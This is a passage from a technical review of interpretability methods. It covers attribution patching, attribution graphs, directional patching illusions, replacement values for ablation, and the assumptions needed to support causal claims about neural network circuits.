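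A one-step curvature correction can miss a dormant backup. In the toy network, the second derivative at P = 4 is zero, so the correction leaves the estimate at −4. With five steps, the gradient is 1 at P = 4 and P = 3.2, and 0 at the three lower values, which gives an estimate of −1.6. More steps would bring the estimate closer to −1, the true effect of noising. A better approximation to patching therefore captures B's compensation more accurately, which moves the score further from the 4 that P contributes.

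The latest refinement, from Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, corrects the estimates with a few actual patches. They observe that on a single prompt many components' errors have the same sign. They patch a small sample of neurons, chosen across the whole range of scores, and add the sample's median error to the estimate for every neuron they have not measured. They use the remaining computing time to patch the neurons with the largest estimates. In Gemma-2-9B, the average error was 17% to 26% lower than when they used the same computing time only to patch the neurons with the largest estimates.

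The sample has to be typical of the unmeasured neurons. The error rose in eight of nine settings when the median error of the highest-scoring neurons was used instead. Corrections learned from earlier prompts are also unreliable. For average effects of attention heads, they cut the error by 75% to 79% on factual prompts in two Qwen models but raised it by 52% on IOI in one of those models.

### Attribution graphs

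Researchers can change the model so that a linear estimate is exact, instead of improving the approximation. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) does this to draw attribution graphs, which map how a model computes its answer to one prompt. A companion paper led by Lindsey applies the method to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

MLPs are the main obstacle to such a map. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explain in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that an interpretable feature is typically a combination of very many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. Ameisen and colleagues therefore train a substitute, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the MLP outputs from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later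 ones.

In an 18-layer test model, the largest version of the substitute predicted the same next token as the original on only half of the prompts. For each prompt they study, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add back the part of each MLP output that the substitute misses, as a fixed error term. They also freeze the attention weights and the normalization scale at their values from the ordinary run. The resulting model matches the original exactly on that prompt.

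With these parts frozen, the only remaining nonlinearity is the threshold at which each feature becomes active. The edge from a source feature s to a target t is

A = a_s · w,

where a_s is the source's activation and w adds up all the linear routes between the two features that do not pass through another feature. The routes run along the residual stream and through attention heads with fixed weights. A feature's input is the sum of its incoming edges.

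Removing s while holding everything else fixed lowers t's input by exactly A. Because the frozen values come from the same prompt, the edge is therefore a natural direct effect with the sign reversed. The edge is also what attribution patching would give for zero ablation in the frozen model, where the straight-line assumption is true. Compensation cannot shrink an edge because no later feature, attention head or normalization step can respond.

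Compensation can still be missing from the graph. Suppose P and B in the toy network were features. On the clean prompt, P has an edge of 4 to the output. B receives 3 from the input and −4 from P, so its total input is −1 and it stays inactive. Attribution graphs include only active features, so B does not appear. The graph correctly shows that P supplies the whole output, but it does not show that the output would fall by only 1 without P. An active feature that counteracted P would appear with a negative edge to the output.

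Inactive features matter in real models. The Anthropic researchers compared Claude 3.5 Haiku's processing of prompts about Michael Jordan and an invented "Michael Batkin", and found features for declining to answer that become inactive when the model recognizes a name. Ameisen and colleagues suggest a more general search, which is to ablate active features and look for inactive ones that switch on. Conditional co-ablation is a similar way to look for backup heads.

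With attention frozen, the graph also omits why a head attends to a particular position. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends in "Aunt", the graph attributes the prediction "Sally" to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show that the model attended to that word because "Aunt" came before it. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options but not to the computation that identifies 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" in many such cases.

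Much of the self-repair in the IOI circuit would go undetected for the same reason, because it depends on negative and backup heads changing where they attend.

### Checking the graphs by intervention

Ameisen and colleagues test their graphs by changing features in the original model. They usually change a group of related features at once and set each one to the negative of its ordinary value. Within a chosen range of layers, the MLP outputs change only by the amount that these features write. MLPs after that range recompute freely. Attention weights stay at their original values throughout.

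The range of layers determines which effect the test measures. In one prompt, the model completes the acronym of the "National Digital Analytics Group" with "DAG". Features for the word "Analytics" act mainly through features in layer 13 and beyond that promote the letters of the answer. If the range ends before layer 13, those later features can still change in response. Extending the range towards the last layer blocks more of these indirect routes, so the effect on the answer shrinks. The test then shifts from measuring something close to the total effect, apart from changes in attention, towards measuring the direct effect.

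The results of interventions usually agree with the graphs in direction. For 36 + 59, the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has separate routes for the last digit and the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the model's answer from 95 to 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit became 8, as in 9 + 9. But suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91 rather than the 92 that the same reasoning predicts.

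These tests are lenient in two ways. For each group of features in the acronym example, the researchers chose the range of layers that reduced the answer's score most, which made an effect easier to find. They also froze attention in the test, as in the graph, so a prediction can succeed even if the attention heads would have compensated in an ordinary run.

Broader checks gave more mixed results. Ameisen and colleagues compute an influence score from the graph to predict how much one feature affects another through all routes. The score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect on the second feature of ablating the first. It uses the absolute values of the edges, so two routes that cancel each other both raise it. The score can therefore rank features well without predicting the size or sign of a net effect.

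Ameisen and colleagues also made the same small changes in the frozen model and the original one. One layer later, the resulting changes pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. They then diverged more with each layer, far more in size than in direction. The researchers suspect this is because the frozen normalization cannot rescale the residual stream after a change. An edge is therefore most reliable as a description of one step on one prompt, and a graph is a poor basis for predicting how an ablation in an early layer will affect the final output.

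Other researchers can run these checks with *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library that computes the graphs and lets users set features to chosen values. Zhang and Wang report that their second-order gradient correction improves scores for learned features as well as for heads and neurons. The correction estimates effects with later components free to respond, so comparing its estimates with the frozen edges could show where a graph leaves out a large response.

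## Effects created by the intervention itself

Compensation usually makes a component look less important than it is. Interventions can also cause the opposite error by making part of a network look important when it contributes nothing in ordinary runs. This can happen when a replacement value puts the network into a state that no input produces and later components respond to that state.

### Patching along one direction

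The patching experiments so far mostly replaced a component's whole output. Many researchers think that models represent features as directions in activation space, so they also patch one direction at a time. Let h be a component's activation on the current prompt, h' its activation on another prompt, and v a vector of length 1. The patched activation is

h + (v · h' − v · h) v.

This takes the value along v from the other prompt and leaves everything at right angles to v unchanged.

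Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how such a patch can mislead. Their smallest example has one input x, three hidden units and one output:

h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0 · h₁ + 2 · h₂ + 1 · h₃ = x.

Only h₃ carries the input to the output. The unit h₁ varies with the input but is disconnected, because its output weight is 0. The unit h₂ could affect the output but is dormant, because it is 0 on every input. The table shows what happens when x is 1 and the patch comes from a run where x is 5.

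| What we patch | Hidden units afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ only | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ only | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ and h₂ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ only | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| The direction (1, −1, 0)/√2 | (3, −2, 1) | −3 |

Patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes the output exactly as patching h₃ does. Along this direction, the two inputs differ only in h₁, but the patch adds half of that difference to h₂, which did not affect the output before the patch.

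We added the last row to show how this relates to compensation. The two diagonal directions have opposite effects, +4 and −4, and patching both together is the same as patching h₁ and h₂ in full, which has no effect. Each patch correctly measures the indirect effect through its direction, but it would be wrong to conclude that the network uses either direction to transmit the input.

### The same pattern in the IOI circuit

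Makelov and colleagues found a similar direction in GPT-2 small. They were looking for the direction that carries the position signal from the S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 to the later name movers, so they patched between prompts that differ only in the order of the two names in the first clause. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction by gradient descent until patching along it produces the desired output. They trained one direction in the hidden neurons of the layer 8 MLP, which seems to contribute little to the task, and another in the residual stream after layer 8.

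The MLP's output matrix turns 3,072 neuron activations into 768 numbers, so activation changes along at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on the rest of the model. Makelov and colleagues split the MLP direction into a disconnected part, which lies within these dimensions, and a connected part, which lies outside them. For the residual stream, they counted a part as disconnected if the name movers' queries do not read it. The table gives the fall in the logit difference and, in brackets, the share of predictions that flipped to the wrong name.

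| What they patched | Layer 8 MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Trained direction | 46.7% (4.2%) | 140.7% (74.8%) |
| Its connected part only | 13.5% (0.2%) | 127.5% (63.1%) |
| Its disconnected part only | 0% (0%) | 13.9% (0.4%) |
| Whole activation | −8% (0%) | 123.6% (54.8%) |

In the residual stream, the first, second and fourth rows roughly agree. In the MLP, patching along the trained direction removes almost half of the logit difference, but patching the whole activation slightly increases it. Removing the disconnected part of the MLP direction also eliminates most of the direction's effect, as we would expect if the patch opens a dormant route.

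The researchers found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices, so finding such a direction does not show that the MLP learned anything about the task. They expect to find one in most MLPs that lie between two communicating components. They recommend patching the residual stream instead, because all information at that token position passes through it.

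Dormant routes may also explain why Hase and colleagues found that the location of a fact does not predict where to edit it. Makelov and colleagues trained directions in GPT-2 XL and found that patching along them changed the facts the model recalled, although patching the whole MLP had almost no effect. They showed that ROME edits in layers 20 to 35 closely resemble an intervention along a single direction. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction in the layers they tested, the new answer gained almost no probability, so these edits probably work through dormant routes too.

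### Are these effects illusions?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". (Geiger is also an author of the conference version of the original paper.) They argue that removing the disconnected part can make a correct direction fail the test. In the linear example, the direction of h₃ is

(0, 0, 1) = (0, −0.4, 0.8) + (0, 0.4, 0.2).

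The first vector on the right has no effect on the output. Patching with only the second changes the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so h₃ keeps only 20% of its effect. The misleading direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 keeps 40% by the same calculation, so it scores higher on the test than h₃.

These percentages depend on leaving the connected part shorter than length 1. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling it to length 1 would make the loss larger, but in this network rescaling removes the loss. Both directions become (0, 2, 1)/√5, and patching along that vector gives an output of 5. The test therefore cannot distinguish good directions from bad ones here, with or without rescaling. Patching a whole component is more informative. If h₁ and h₂ represent the MLP and h₃ the route around it, patching the whole MLP leaves the output at 1.

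Wu and colleagues also argue that a direction that flips only 4.2% of predictions has not captured anything relevant. They point out that lowering the right answer's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 halves the logit difference without changing the model's behaviour. But the average logit difference in this task is about 3.5, so a 46.7% fall is substantial. Makelov and colleagues add that several components often carry the same signal, so one component can matter without flipping the answer alone.

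The objection to the factual recall experiment is stronger because each direction was trained on a single pair of facts and may work only for that pair. In the conference version, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) say their results suggest the problem is worst when a direction overfits a small data set. The IOI directions do not have this weakness, because the researchers tested them on new names and sentence templates.

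The two teams agree on the main IOI measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, the directions they found produced the intended answer in 70% of cases in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. The teams disagree about whether a direction belongs to the model's mechanism if its effect is normally cancelled out. Makelov and colleagues concede that the MLP could contain two meaningful directions that cancel each other, but consider this unlikely, partly because random weights give the same result. Either way, the MLP as a whole transmits almost none of the difference between the prompts, so the 46.7% figure does not measure its contribution to the intact model's answer.

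### Activations outside the natural range

Interventions that don't use trained directions can have the same problem. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that many interventions produce activations unlike those of any ordinary input. Suppose natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 centered at the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are on its edge, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc. Grant and colleagues also measured such departures for three common methods, including DAS.

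They consider a departure harmless if it does not affect the computation that a claim is about. For example, if later layers use only the sign of a value, its exact size does not matter. A departure can be harmful if it activates a pathway that natural activations leave inactive. Their example has three units:

u₁ = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄).

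The network assigns an input to class A if the three units sum to more than 0, and to class B otherwise. Each class has two natural activations.

| Activation | h | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Second A | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| First B | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Second B | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B after the patch | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
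| Average of both As | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |

The patch adds the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). It changes the first B to an A, but only through u₃, which is 0 for every natural activation. The result shows that the patch can control the decision, but it does not show how the network normally recognizes an A.

A patch can also have side effects that appear only in other contexts. Grant and colleagues add to the network a class C that wins when a separate context signal is strong enough. The signal must exceed 1.25 with natural activations but only 0.75 with the patched activation, so tests with signals below 0.75 would miss the change.

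Their remedy adds a penalty to DAS training. The penalty pulls each patched activation towards the average of natural activations with the intended values of the relevant variables. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty brought patched activations closer to natural ones without reducing accuracy. In a synthetic task, the penalty reduced a measure of the distance between patched and natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007, and the trained directions transferred better to new classes.

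Grant and colleagues warn that smaller departures can still activate hidden pathways, and they have no general method for identifying harmful ones. In the last row of the table, which we added, the average of two natural A activations is classified as B, so an average is not always a safe target.

### Choosing a replacement value

Ablation raises the same problem. Zero ablation can change the normalization scale, and even mean ablation can change the activation by an uncontrolled amount. Optimal ablation uses the constant that does the least damage on average. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson prove that no replacement drawn independently of the input can do less, because the average damage from random replacements is an average over constants and can't be lower than the damage from the best one.

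To check the method, Li and Janson ranked components using four types of ablation and compared each ranking with the one obtained by replacing each component's output with its output on a prompt with different names. The rank correlation was 0.907 for optimal ablation, 0.828 for resample ablation, 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation.

However, the definition does not require the optimal constant to be close to natural values. The search could find a constant that activates a dormant route, which then performs part of the component's function. This would make the component look less important than it is.

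The choice also affects scores for whole circuits. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six decisions behind such a score:

- the size of the components
- whether to ablate components, connections or whole paths
- the replacement value
- the token positions
- whether to remove clean values or restore them
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else.

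Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies, each of which differed from the others in at least one of these decisions. They found that small changes in method often altered faithfulness scores considerably, and concluded that the ablation partly defines the task a circuit has to perform. For instance, a circuit tested with zero ablation also has to supply the general grammar that mean ablation preserves.

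The choice of replacement values also affected the results in *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), which kept only the components of its circuits and replaced everything else. The model's prediction stayed the same in 33% of cases when the replacements were zeros, but in only 3% when they were values from other inputs. Zeros scored higher partly because they removed components that oppose the answer, so 33% overstates how well the circuits work. Training the replacement values doesn't solve every problem, since in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026), constants trained to match the full model's output distribution did not reliably make a circuit reproduce the model's errors.

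The choice of replacement can determine whether circuits appear specialized. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) tested whether circuits found on one band of inputs work better on that band than on others. They did under resample ablation in every model, but the advantage disappeared under zero ablation and was not statistically significant under mean ablation. The zero-ablation result is limited evidence against specialization in the larger models, because their accuracy fell to almost nothing, which left little room for a difference.

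Some conclusions depend less on the choice of replacement. Gong and colleagues repeated their search for backup heads with zero, mean, resampled and random Gaussian replacements. The AUC for ordinary ablation effects ranged from 0.603 to 0.753, but the ranking by growth in effect changed little, probably because the growth score compares two model states under the same replacement, so part of the error cancels.

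### Tiny circuits in a model of fly vision

*FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) reports an extreme case in flyvis, a model of the fruit fly's visual system. Its wiring follows a map of the fly's neurons, and its developers trained it to estimate motion in films. The model has 64 cell types and 604 classes of connection between them, which are the components here.

Dhawan searched for small sets of connections that reproduced the model's response to moving patterns. The search kept the chosen connections and replaced the current through each of the others with its average over time on the same film. A set passed if it reproduced the full model's direction of motion to within 45 degrees, the size of its response to within a factor of two, and a normal level of activity on at least six of eight films.

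The search ran on ten trained versions of the model with two stimuli each, and it found a passing set in 16 of the 20 cases. The median size was 4.5 connections. Only 3 of the 16 sets contained a path from the light-sensitive cells to the part of the model that reports motion, so the other 13 could not have carried information about the film from input to output.

The information came from the replacement values instead. The average currents differ between films, so they gave the rest of the model information about which film was playing. If we replaced every current with its exact value from the same film, the output would be normal even if the circuit were empty. Averaging over time removes only some of this information.

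Path patching also holds other components at their values on the same prompt. This is correct for measuring a direct effect, but it can't show that a circuit is sufficient, because the components outside the circuit still carry information about the input. Li and Janson's definition of total ablation requires replacement values to be independent of the input, which rules out same-prompt values.

When Dhawan replaced the other currents with zeros, the search found no set of up to 60 connections that passed in any of the ten versions. He recommends measuring single connections with averages from films that show other directions of motion instead of zeros. Switching to these averages left about 16 of the 20 most important connections unchanged. The leak therefore distorted the search for small circuits far more than it distorted the top of the ranking.

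Researchers also have to calculate gradient scores for the same replacement they use in the intervention. Dhawan's attribution patching scores had a rank correlation of 0.872 with the measured effects of substituting these averages when he calculated the scores for that substitution, but only 0.126 when he calculated them for zero ablation.

### Disclosing the assumptions behind a causal claim

Each of these errors involves an unstated assumption about what an intervention does. In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) propose that every interpretability paper making a causal claim should disclose its identification assumptions, the conditions under which the measured effect supports the claim. They recommend that the abstract state whether the claim is causal, and that the paper name the strategy that supports it, list the assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusions would change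 if the assumptions failed.

Lin and Liu list three assumptions for activation patching: the chosen components account for all the causal pathways (completeness), patching does not activate dormant parallel circuits (pathway exclusivity), and the outcome measure reflects the property of interest (metric sufficiency).

They checked ten papers and found no dedicated section on identification assumptions in any of them. They report the same result for a set of 30 papers, but the coders for that set saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they could not know whether the full papers had such a section. The coders also often disagreed about whether a paper had partly disclosed its assumptions.

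We can test the proposal on the layer 8 MLP direction from the IOI experiment. Suppose a researcher found this direction with DAS and wanted to claim that the model uses it to represent the order of the names.

| Disclosure | Application to the MLP direction |
|---|---|
| Type of claim | Causal: the direction transmits name order in ordinary runs |
| Strategy | Patch the direction between prompts that differ only in name order |
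| Assumptions | Completeness, pathway exclusivity and metric sufficiency |
| Test | Patch the whole MLP; the logit difference rises by 8% instead of falling by 46.7% |
| Consequence | The direction can steer the answer, but the claim that the model uses it loses its support |

The proposal works fairly well here. The assumption of pathway exclusivity fails, and stating it would have given the researcher a reason to patch the whole MLP. The result narrows the claim without discarding the measurement. But stating the assumptions would not have settled the dispute over whether the metric is sufficient, because one side emphasizes the fall in the logit difference and the other emphasizes the 4.2% of predictions that flipped. Completeness matters less, because a direction can transmit part of a signal without being the only route.

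The list also omits two conditions that matter in other cases. It does not require replacement values to be free of information about the input, the assumption that failed in the fly model. It also does not require researchers to report which later components could change in response to the intervention. If a researcher noised a name mover and stated all three assumptions, readers still would not know whether the reported effect included compensation by later heads.
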